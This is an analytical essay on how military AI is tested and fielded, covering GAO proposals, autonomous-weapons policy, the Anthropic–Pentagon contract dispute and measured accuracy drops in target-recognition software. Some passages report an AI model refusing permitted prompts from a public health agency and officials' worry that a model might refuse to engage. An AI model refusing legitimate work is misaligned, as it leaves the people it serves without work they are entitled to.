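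A record then has to reach people who can retrain the model, as seems to have happened with Helsing's older drone. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with vendors didn't secure the rights. For data the Pentagon does control, the strategy lets the Chief Digital and AI Office order its release to any cleared user with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses has to justify it within seven days.

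According to Hastings's summary, programme managers' pay will depend partly on how soon they deliver. A manager who reports a serious fault may have to halt deliveries, and may lose pay as a result. Pay will also depend on mission outcomes, which gives managers a reason to report faults, but those outcomes take longer to appear than a missed delivery date.

Security approval can delay a fix even after the developer has finished it. War on the Rocks reports that approval for a government network takes 12 to 18 months, a pace that suits systems that rarely change. Supporters of early fielding reasonably complain that a company gains little from correcting its model in two weeks if the new version then waits a year for approval. Congress has written continuous approval into law to address this delay.

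Even two weeks can be too long to wait for a fix. War on the Rocks cites a claim by the Maven programme that it has reached 5,000 targets in a day. At that pace, a fault affecting one target in 1,000 would cause five errors a day and 70 in two weeks, minus any that human reviewers caught. Seventy errors might mean some wasted flights for a surveillance drone, but in a list of buildings to bomb they could kill families, which a later software update could not undo. The case for testing in use is therefore much weaker for systems whose mistakes can kill people.

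The case for early fielding is stronger for a country at war. Ukrainian crews see every week how their drones perform against Russian jamming. An American unit that receives a new drone in peacetime will fly it mostly on training grounds, with the same shortage of jammers and decoys that made its formal test unrealistic. Early fielding then gives the unit more practice without showing how the drone performs against an enemy. Swarm Forge could reduce this problem if its opposing teams are free to adapt.

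Many faults, such as unstable video like the HX-2's, occur without an enemy and can be found on a test range. No range can reproduce a thinking opponent, so there is good reason not to wait for a perfect test, but ordinary tests are still worth running. Hegseth's 85% solution also depends on them, because someone has to identify the missing 15%.

### GAO's middle course

In December 2025 GAO proposed four practices for finding problems earlier, so that weapons programmes can move faster without testing less. It took them from companies that develop complex products quickly. GAO thinks the delays that programmes often blame on problems found in testing are caused by unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will do in tests. Testing exposes the flaws in these plans late.

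Testers would join a programme while its staff are still writing the acquisition strategy, so they could ask for access to the company's data and design models before the government signs a contract that leaves it out. Developmental and operational testers would work together in short, repeated rounds, starting with the simplest version worth fielding. They would use digital twins, which are virtual copies of a system that engineers update to match the real one, and digital threads, which link a system's design and test records over its life. Test plans would include agreements with the troops who will use the weapon on how testers will collect their views throughout.

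For a target-recognition drone, each retrained model might first fly thousands of simulated missions on the digital twin. It would then make a few dozen real flights with ordinary soldiers, whose complaints would shape the next version. The plan would settle in advance who records failures and who gets the data, which would address much of what can go wrong when troops do the testing. Its weakness is that it may not prepare the drone for what an enemy does. The companies that GAO studied make products for customers and don't have to plan for opponents who jam them on purpose. A digital twin can closely simulate a drone's airframe and radio, but it can include an opponent's next decoy only if somebody guesses what that decoy will be.

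GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for buying software and urgently needed equipment already contained some of these practices. The policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons, largely lacked them, as did the planning documents of the programmes GAO examined. In 13 recommendations, GAO asked the defence secretary and the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force to make the practices compulsory.

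Much of this resembles Hegseth's overhaul, which also favours short cycles and constant contact with users. The main difference is that GAO would require every programme to involve testers from the start, while the overhaul leaves more decisions to executives judged mainly on speed. GAO didn't assess the overhaul, because Hegseth announced it months after GAO had sent the Pentagon its draft. GAO stands by all 13 recommendations, including the six that the Pentagon didn't fully accept. The Pentagon could easily put them into force when it rewrites its main acquisition instructions, as the overhaul calls for.

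## The case for withholding uses that cannot yet be validated

Warren and Hegseth disagree about when to test, but both expect testing to eventually show whether a system is good enough. Others doubt that any test available today can show this for some uses, mainly weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's approval. They want governments to wait until such a test exists.

Suppose an army will accept a drone that attacks the wrong target, such as an ambulance, no more than once in 1,000 attacks. To be 95% confident that the drone meets that standard, testers need about 3,000 realistic test attacks with no such mistakes. They can't collect this evidence in combat, where each mistake could kill someone. If the company released a new version every month, testers would have to start again each time and run 100 attacks a day to keep up. Simulators can run that many, but only against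 enemies that somebody has already modelled.

This arithmetic doesn't show how low the error rate has to be. A drone that attacks the wrong thing once in 500 times would fail, yet it might still make fewer mistakes than the tired crew it replaced. People who want to withhold a use until it is reliable enough should therefore state what error rate they would accept, and compare the machine's error rate with that of whoever does the job now.

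### Who wants to wait

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has urged governments to agree on binding international rules for autonomous weapons. It wants to ban weapons whose effects their users can't adequately predict, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians. Better evidence that a weapon's effects are predictable could exempt it from the first ban but not the second, which rests mainly on ethical grounds.

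Campaign groups also want international limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) said the Pentagon's current policy on autonomous weapons does not adequately address their ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. The United Nations had set 2026 as its target for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed the subject for over a decade without agreeing on a treaty, partly because they can't agree on how to define these weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

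Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude, asked for much less than a treaty binding every government that joined it. It wanted a term in its own contract that would have restricted only what one customer did with its product. Its objection to autonomous weapons was explicitly about the present. In a public statement, Anthropic called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defence, but it considered today's frontier models, the most capable AI systems, too unreliable to power them.

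### What US policy requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

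The directive requires the Pentagon to verify a weapon's hardware and software and test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Most autonomous weapons also need the two senior reviews, before development and before fielding, though some types, such as cyber weapons, are exempt. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made both points about the 2012 version, and they remain true of the 2023 revision.

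Applied strictly, the testing rule already requires officials to withhold some weapons, because a weapon that can't be tested realistically shouldn't pass. However, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can probably waive the rule, and the directive doesn't define the "appropriate" level of human judgment. The United States told the UN in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the situation.

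It's also hard to tell which weapons are autonomous. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly find and track targets and carry out a whole mission alone. In practice an operator has made the final decision to attack, so the same drone would be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on its orders. The article also describes a hypothetical case in which a commander sends a swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it's unclear whether the commander selected those targets.

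President Trump's Memorandum 11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether he met the deadline.

Other Pentagon documents point towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the military approved a targeting doctrine that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. The doctrine says American forces may need "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future warfare, but also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth proposed the command in October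 and that an internal memo has since set deadlines for establishing it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

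Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the proposed limits in emails to the Pentagon's Emil Michael. The company believed that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Amodei wrote that the proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing how the military operates. His argument for the surveillance limit was largely different. In a statement carried by TechCentral.ie, he called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, a problem that more reliable software would not fix.

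The Pentagon answered that the government should decide among lawful uses. Hegseth's January AI strategy had already ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. When he met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February, he called their concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not accept by 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

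Anthropic refused. On the 27th, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Claude. In a memo supporting the decision, Michael warned that the military would depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which Anthropic might disable or alter during a war. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

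On 1 May the Pentagon expanded its approved frontier vendors from one to eight. This made it much easier to replace a company that set limits, but having more suppliers doesn't make any model more reliable.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The law at issue in her court concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had denied the company due process. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose a different vendor.

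Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. This law covers "any person" who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

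MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the designation for threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk being labelled a security threat.

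On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Meanwhile, the ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

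The two courts described Anthropic's control over Claude differently, though neither had to decide whether the model was reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. Judge Lin found that Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, change a delivered model or shut it down, and that its limits on military use existed only in the contract. The D.C. Circuit majority thought Anthropic could enforce its contract through training. Both can be true, since Anthropic couldn't alter the model the Pentagon already had but could train the next one to refuse more.

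### The clause against vendor control

Trump's Memorandum 11 turned the Pentagon's objection into policy for all national security agencies. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of" an AI system troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including contracts under which those companies are subcontractors. They may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

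The ban on unapproved changes helps testers, because a test result is of little use if the vendor can replace the model the next day. The ban on preventing use clearly covers a remote off-switch, but it's less clear whether it covers a contract term that the vendor can't enforce technically. The Anthropic dispute suggests that officials will apply it to such terms. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, expects agencies to write the memorandum's principles into their contracts.

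A vendor that warns agencies about an unreliable use helps them meet the memorandum's own reliability requirement, but it risks losing its contract if it writes the warning into binding terms.

### What the vendor knows, and what the customer knows

Anthropic trained Claude and had studied its failures, so it was in a better position than the Pentagon to know how the model behaves in general. Its warning also deserves more weight than a vendor's praise for its own product, because an agreement worth up to $200 million gave it a commercial reason to keep quiet. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for publicity, and it may benefit from a reputation for caution, but that doesn't make Claude any more reliable.

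The Pentagon knows much more than Anthropic about the battlefield, including what a missile crew can check in 20 seconds and what would happen if nobody fired. A language model might be too unreliable to pick out people in a city but good enough to choose among incoming missiles over an empty sea. Anthropic's limit covered both uses, and the company couldn't see how the military used its model. Its warning to the Pentagon was credible, but in Judge Lin's summary of the emails, neither side gave a failure rate for Claude in a weapon or proposed an acceptable one.

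The Pentagon also had good reason to object to having to ask for permission during an operation. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, if Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement would have been unworkable during a missile attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty whenever it reserves control over lawful military uses, even if it has no plan for sabotage.

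Anthropic feared that an autonomous weapon would attack when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon feared that one would refuse to attack when it should. In 2025, Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Testers can look for refusals fairly easily by giving the model thousands of realistic tasks before deployment, although they may miss one that occurs only in rare circumstances.

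Officials have sometimes exaggerated how much Anthropic prohibited. Michael told CNBC in November that its terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Lin described negotiations in which Anthropic had given up all but the two limits. Amodei also confirmed that the company did not object to the use of its tools in a military operation that one of its executives had asked about.

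Anthropic's limit was in one respect narrow for a company worried about reliability, because it allowed language models to summarise intelligence or rank possible targets as long as people made the final decision. Language models are more likely to be used for these tasks than to steer a missile. A wrong entry in a target list can be as deadly as a drone's targeting error if the people reviewing the list don't catch it.

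### The right to decide without the means to check

The Pentagon's case for "all lawful uses" is about who should decide how a model is used, and an elected government has a better claim to that decision than a company. But an officer still needs to know what the model will do, and without that knowledge she may not be able to tell whether a use is lawful. The laws of war require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and she can't judge whether an autonomous weapon will do so if nobody has measured how often it confuses the two.

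Before each new Claude model goes into use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies run security tests and evaluate its answers to realistic prompts against earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't supervise this work. These tests can show whether the model summarises reports well, but they don't test how an autonomous weapon performs against an enemy who hides and deceives.

Michael's memo also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Judge Lin noted that a delivered model can't change on its own, which answers the fear of secret changes. But a model's performance can also drift when an enemy changes tactics, so every model needs continued testing, whoever made it.

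Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They were questioning whether the Pentagon should have to trust Anthropic. But officials who can't see inside a model well enough to rule out a hidden restriction also can't rule out that it will attack the wrong people. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The Pentagon can avoid a company it distrusts by changing vendors, but it still has to prove that the replacement is reliable.

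### Collecting evidence during a ban

Supporters of early fielding can object that a ban perpetuates itself, because nobody may use the weapon until there is evidence, and the best evidence comes from use. This objection applies more to a ban on development, which would stop most of the work that could show a weapon to be safe, than to a ban on combat use, which still lets companies and armies fly the weapon on ranges, with safeguards, and improve it.

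An army could also carry the software into combat without letting it fire. The drone would record which targets it would have attacked while a human crew made the actual decisions, and analysts would later compare the two sets of decisions. This would expose the software to real weather, jamming and decoys without its mistakes harming anyone. Crews make mistakes too, so analysts would need independent evidence of what each target was. They also couldn't observe how the enemy would have reacted to the software's attacks. Even with these limits, the comparison would produce far more relevant evidence than either side cited in the emails.

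Anthropic said it had offered to work with the Pentagon on making such systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon hadn't accepted. Memorandum 11 still allows for such work because it lists test and evaluation among the possible grounds for an exception to its rule on ending contracts. The Pentagon could therefore study a use that a vendor considers unsafe without either side first conceding the right to decide whether that use is allowed.

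## How far does target recognition fall outside its test conditions?

Target-recognition software can lose most of its accuracy when the sensor, the viewing angle or the landscape changes, and the loss may not show in its output. The size of this drop matters to the argument over how much proof is enough. If accuracy fell by only two or three points outside the test conditions, an army could test the software on one range and field it almost anywhere. Researchers have measured the drop most carefully on public collections of radar images. For the Pentagon's own software, only a handful of figures from officials and journalists are public.

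### Why accuracy drops

A recogniser converts an image into a long list of numbers that describe its edges, textures and bright spots. It weights and adds up these numbers to get a score for each kind of object it was trained to recognise, then reports the object with the highest score. Training sets the weights, keeping any that help to separate the labelled pictures. A gun barrel helps to separate tanks from trucks, but mud also helps if the tanks in the training pictures stood in mud and the trucks stood on roads.

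A new sensor or angle changes the image data even though the tank is the same. From the side, a camera records tracks, wheels and a barrel, but from directly above it records a rectangle with a circle on it, so weights that suit the side view may be useless for the overhead view. In new terrain, a model can associate background clues with the wrong object and give a truck in mud a high score for "tank". Snow hides edges and turns dark ground bright. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of a book on Project Maven, told The Wire China that a single drop of spray can disrupt tracking on a boat that has only one camera.

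Camouflage and decoys are a harder problem than weather because an enemy chooses them to defeat recognition software. A camouflage net breaks up the outline the software has learned, and a decoy reproduces it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He gave no counts, but a manufacturer has little reason to understate what such software can do. He expects automatic targeting to work better in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open.

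Most recognisers also report a confidence, usually calculated by comparing the scores for each possible label. If the scores are 5 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bush", the standard formula raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives "tank" a confidence of 94%. A picture of a bus might produce the same three scores, and the software would again report a tank with 94% confidence, because the formula doesn't measure how closely the picture resembles the training data. Developers can adjust the formula until answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but they do this using pictures from conditions they already know.

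### The MSTAR benchmark

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. It works at night and through cloud. A vehicle shows up as a cluster of bright spots with a dark shadow behind it. Researchers have mainly tested vehicle recognition in SAR images on MSTAR, a public collection covering ten types of military vehicle, since the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released it in the late 1990s.

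MSTAR has an easy test and several harder ones. The easy test, called the standard operating condition, uses the same individual vehicles as the training set, in the same configuration, as Dong and colleagues explain in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023). Only the viewing direction and the depression angle (how steeply the radar points down) differ. The network trains on 3,671 images taken at 17° and is tested on 3,203 taken at 15°. On flat ground, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a radar shadow of about 8.2 metres at 17° and 9.3 metres at 15°, so the two sets look much alike. Modern networks score about 99% on this test.

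The extended operating conditions change more between training and testing. Some use a different version of the same tank, move parts such as the turret, or add noise to the image. One test in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) trains a network on three types of vehicle at 17° and tests it at up to 45°, where the same vehicle's shadow shrinks to 2.5 metres. There is no single score for extended conditions to compare with the 99%. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) points out that researchers have used so many different mixes of vehicles and conditions that their results can't be compared directly.

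Even the harder tests leave out detection. The review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides target recognition into detection, which finds possible targets in a large image, and classification, which identifies them. Every MSTAR image already has a vehicle in the middle, so a network can score 99% without searching a landscape or distinguishing a vehicle from a rock.

### Networks that recognise the ground

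A network can do well on MSTAR without seeing the vehicle. In the single-author preprint *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the centre of every image, leaving a border of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on what remained. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Radar specialists have known for two decades that MSTAR's training and test images share the same background. Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods were exploiting it. The most likely cause is that each vehicle stood on one patch of ground while the radar flew past at both the training and test angles, but the details of the collection aren't public.

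Shaya's experiment shows that the background contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but not that a network trained on whole images uses that information. Two earlier studies that Shaya summarises come closer to showing that it does. Belloni and colleagues took a trained network that scored 98% and erased the background from its test images, which cut its score to 33%. Erasing the vehicle instead cut it to 27%, so the network relied on the background almost as much as on the vehicle. The network had not been trained on images with erased backgrounds, which may account for part of the fall to 33%. Geng and colleagues avoided that problem by replacing the background with different ground, and accuracy still dropped to between 50% and 60%.

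In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), Li and colleagues measured how much the vehicle, its shadow and the ground each contributed to a network's answer. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. They concluded that networks overfit to the ground, and that tests on MSTAR normally miss this fault because the backgrounds in its training and test images match.

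### A newer benchmark and a change of scene

Liu and colleagues built *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) partly because MSTAR's images came from a single grass field. It has radar images of 40 models of civilian cars, buses, trucks and special vehicles, taken in five places. In one test, a network trains on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and must then recognise vehicles at a factory, in a city and in woodland.

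Shaya ran the same checks on both benchmarks:

| What the network sees | MSTAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The network in the last column had scored 96.8% on new pictures from its two training scenes, so its score fell 74 points with the move. Networks do better in new scenes if they never see most of the background, which is good evidence that the background causes some of their errors. But removing it recovered only eight of the 74 points, so it explains only a small part of the loss. The rest may come from new clutter inside the square, or from other differences between the collections.

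The familiar-scene scores are probably too high because that test splits the images at random. Shaya warns that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. A random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set, so a network can score well by memorising a particular vehicle on a particular spot.

A larger training set of radar images didn't help. The SARATR-X network was pretrained on about 180,000 such images, whereas Shaya's main network started from ordinary photographs. With the vehicle removed from the images, SARATR-X scored four to six points higher than Shaya's main network on the standard tests, so it had learned more about the ground. It scored only 16.8% in new scenes. In the benchmark developers' tests, it did slightly better in new scenes than the photograph-trained network (19.5% against 16.5%), so the ranking is uncertain,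 but both scores are poor.

The 22.8% score is a poor forecast for an army's own software, because telling apart 13 models of car is harder than telling a tank from a truck, and a military developer would train on more than two scenes. The result matters because the score a developer would normally publish, 96.8%, didn't reveal the poor performance.

### What a change of angle costs

Shaya also measured the effect of the depression angle, keeping the number of training images fixed to separate it from the effect of extra data. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. The average fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over two or three angles didn't improve the average, because each angle then had fewer images. Training at more angles might help if there were many more images.

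Gaps in the training data can reduce accuracy more when they affect only some vehicles. An army may have pictures of its own trucks from every angle but of an enemy launcher only from the side. Shaya simulated this by training a network on 30 vehicles at both 15° and 60°, and on ten others at 15° alone. At 60°, the network recognised only 9% of the pictures of those ten, compared with 22.4% when its training had included no vehicles at that angle. It misidentified nearly 90% of them as one of the other 30 vehicles. The network had apparently learned to associate the 60° angle with those 30.

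Shaya describes these errors as confident, but the published results give only the labels the network assigned, and the network had no "unknown" option. The practical advice doesn't depend on whether the errors were confident. A radar operator always knows the angle of an image, so software could compare it with the angles on file for each vehicle and send the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

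### The Air Force's missile test

Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described a similar failure in 2021, according to Defense One's report *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had worked well on images from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The Air Force then gave it images from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

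The 90% is the program's confidence in its answers on the new images, though it is often mistaken for the program's score in the laboratory. Simpson gave no exact score for the old images and didn't say how many images there were. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the test can't show which change lowered the program's accuracy.

Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence than by its accuracy. An officer who knows that a program has low confidence in an answer can ask for a second look, but she has no reason to if it reports 90% confidence in answers that are mostly wrong. He blamed the training data and thought the Air Force should keep developing the technology. More varied data would help, but the military can't photograph Russian or Chinese missiles as easily as a car company photographs pedestrians. Developers increasingly use artificial images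 to make up for the missing photographs, but these also differ from the images the program sees in use.

### Maven in desert, jungle and snow

Maven has the longest record of any military recogniser, and that record includes several changes of terrain. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that when the software first went to Somalia in 2017, more than half of its detections were wrong. It labelled clouds as school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. Some models later had success rates of 70% in Afghanistan, but those rates dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground.

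Target recognition also fell in Ukraine in 2022, with detection scores dropping to between 10% and 30%. Manson told The Wire China that the software couldn't recognise tanks, couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, and failed in snow. The team gathered satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, its contractors retrained the models, and scores began to recover. Supporters of early fielding can fairly call this a success, since no test range had a column of Russian tanks in the snow. But the recovery took time, and Manson notes that an army would need working models most in the opening days of a war.

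The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. War on the Rocks reports that, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and analysts 84%. Maven's figure fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published that year and Air Force Times repeats. That figure came without a matching one for analysts, who also see less in bad weather. The public figures also don't separate missed targets from false alarms, so an operator can't use them to judge how far to trust a screen that shows no targets.

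Maven's developers objected to such comparisons because software can scan far more ground than any person and then pass what it finds to someone to check. Speed can also save lives. An analyst once took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the view of a drone that was about to strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found him in under a second. But *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still making ten false detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, searching a 20-by-20-kilometre area would produce 4,000 false detections.

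Central Command used Maven heavily in its 2026 campaign against Iran, but nobody has published a newer accuracy figure to compare with the 60%. In 2023 the Pentagon started a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and in the summer of 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy at sea is still short of what anyone would want. She also says attempts to run such models on drones themselves have not succeeded, partly because of late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting one model to many kinds of drone (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*).

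Some officials would accept weak recognition at sea. They told Manson that in a war they could declare an area of the Pacific hostile once civilian ships had had time to leave. Software would then need only to detect a ship, not identify it. This would make the technical problem much easier, but the software would no longer distinguish an enemy ship from a friendly one, or from a fishing boat that had stayed behind, and so could not protect either.

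Kraus reports that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Any scores the Pentagon keeps for each type of object, terrain and weather are not public. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon has no independent benchmarking that could show whether the gap with human analysts has closed.

Militaries need a way to notice when target recognition stops working reliably. In 2023, a National Academies committee pointed to makers of self-driving cars, some of which save recordings of moments when the software and the driver disagree and use them for retraining. Military units would have to send such recordings home, but those near the front often lack the bandwidth. The committee wanted each retrained model tested under both the old and new conditions.

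### How many trials proof takes

Testers need only a few pictures to find a collapse in accuracy like the one in the Philippines, provided they test there. Software that is right 30% of the time has less than a 0.2% chance of getting eight or more out of ten pictures right. Proving that failures are rare takes far more trials.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials with no failures, testers find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, and can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is lower. For small failure rates, that value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred trials without a failure therefore show that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 trials, because 0.99²⁹⁸ is still slightly above 0.05. The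 same formula gives the 3,000 test attacks needed to show an error rate below one in 1,000.

A system can fail once in testing and still be shown to have a failure rate below 1%, but this takes more trials. A test plan that allows for one failure needs 473 trials, and a plan that allows for two needs 628.

The formula applies only if the trials are independent. At 30 frames a second, three hundred frames of video show just ten seconds of one tank on one afternoon. If the software recognises the tank in the first frame, it will probably recognise it in the rest, so the video is worth little more than a single trial. Testers need different tanks on different days, which costs much more than running the software on another picture.

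It also assumes that the trials match the conditions of use. If 15 of the 299 trials took place in snow, all without a failure, the other 284 provide little evidence of how the system performs in snow. Fifteen trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 18%. An army that expects to fight in winter would need nearly 300 trials in snow alone.

### Covering more conditions with fewer trials

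Testing four versions each of five factors (the sensor, viewing angle, terrain, weather and the enemy's concealment) would produce 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Running 299 trials of each combination would require 306,176 trials, which would take more than eight years at 100 a day.

Statisticians reduce the number of combinations they must test with designed experiments, which use a small, balanced set. With five factors at four levels each, 16 combinations are enough to pair every level of each factor exactly once with every level of every other factor. Snow appears in four of the 16, each time with a different sensor, angle, terrain and type of concealment. When testers average those four results and compare them with the averages for rain, fog and clear sky, the other factors cancel out, leaving the effect of the weather.

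The cancelling works only if the factors' effects add together. Suppose snow alone lowers accuracy by 20 points and a steep angle alone lowers it by 15. Testers using the 16-combination plan have to assume that the two together lower it by 35. If the drop is really 70, because snow hides the vehicle's edges and the steep angle removes its shadow, the extra loss will show up as an effect of something else, such as the sensor. A 64-combination plan prevents this confusion. Testers who want to measure the joint effect of every pair of factors can use a 256-combination plan, but they still have to assume that groups of three or more factors have no additional joint effect.

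Such assumptions are safer for a howitzer than for a learned recogniser. In Shaya's angle experiments, a network trained on images at 30° was 71% accurate on images at 45°, but one trained at 45° was only 42% accurate at 60°, although the gap was 15° in both cases. A tester who had measured only the first case would have badly misjudged the second. If a recogniser fails only when one kind of terrain, one kind of weather and one kind of net occur together, a 16-combination plan has only a one-in-four chance of including all three together, while the 64-combination plan includes them together once.

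A test plan covers only the conditions listed in it, so someone would have had to think of "tank without a turret" before the war in Ukraine to test for it.

Designed experiments are still far better than testing under whatever conditions are convenient. Ten trials in each of 16 combinations make 160 trials. Forty of them would be in snow, which is more than enough to reveal a general fall from 90% to 30%. Testers can then look for worse combinations near the ones that failed, and save the runs of 299 trials for the conditions in which troops will rely on the software most.

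## Do drones that pass demonstrations work in the field?

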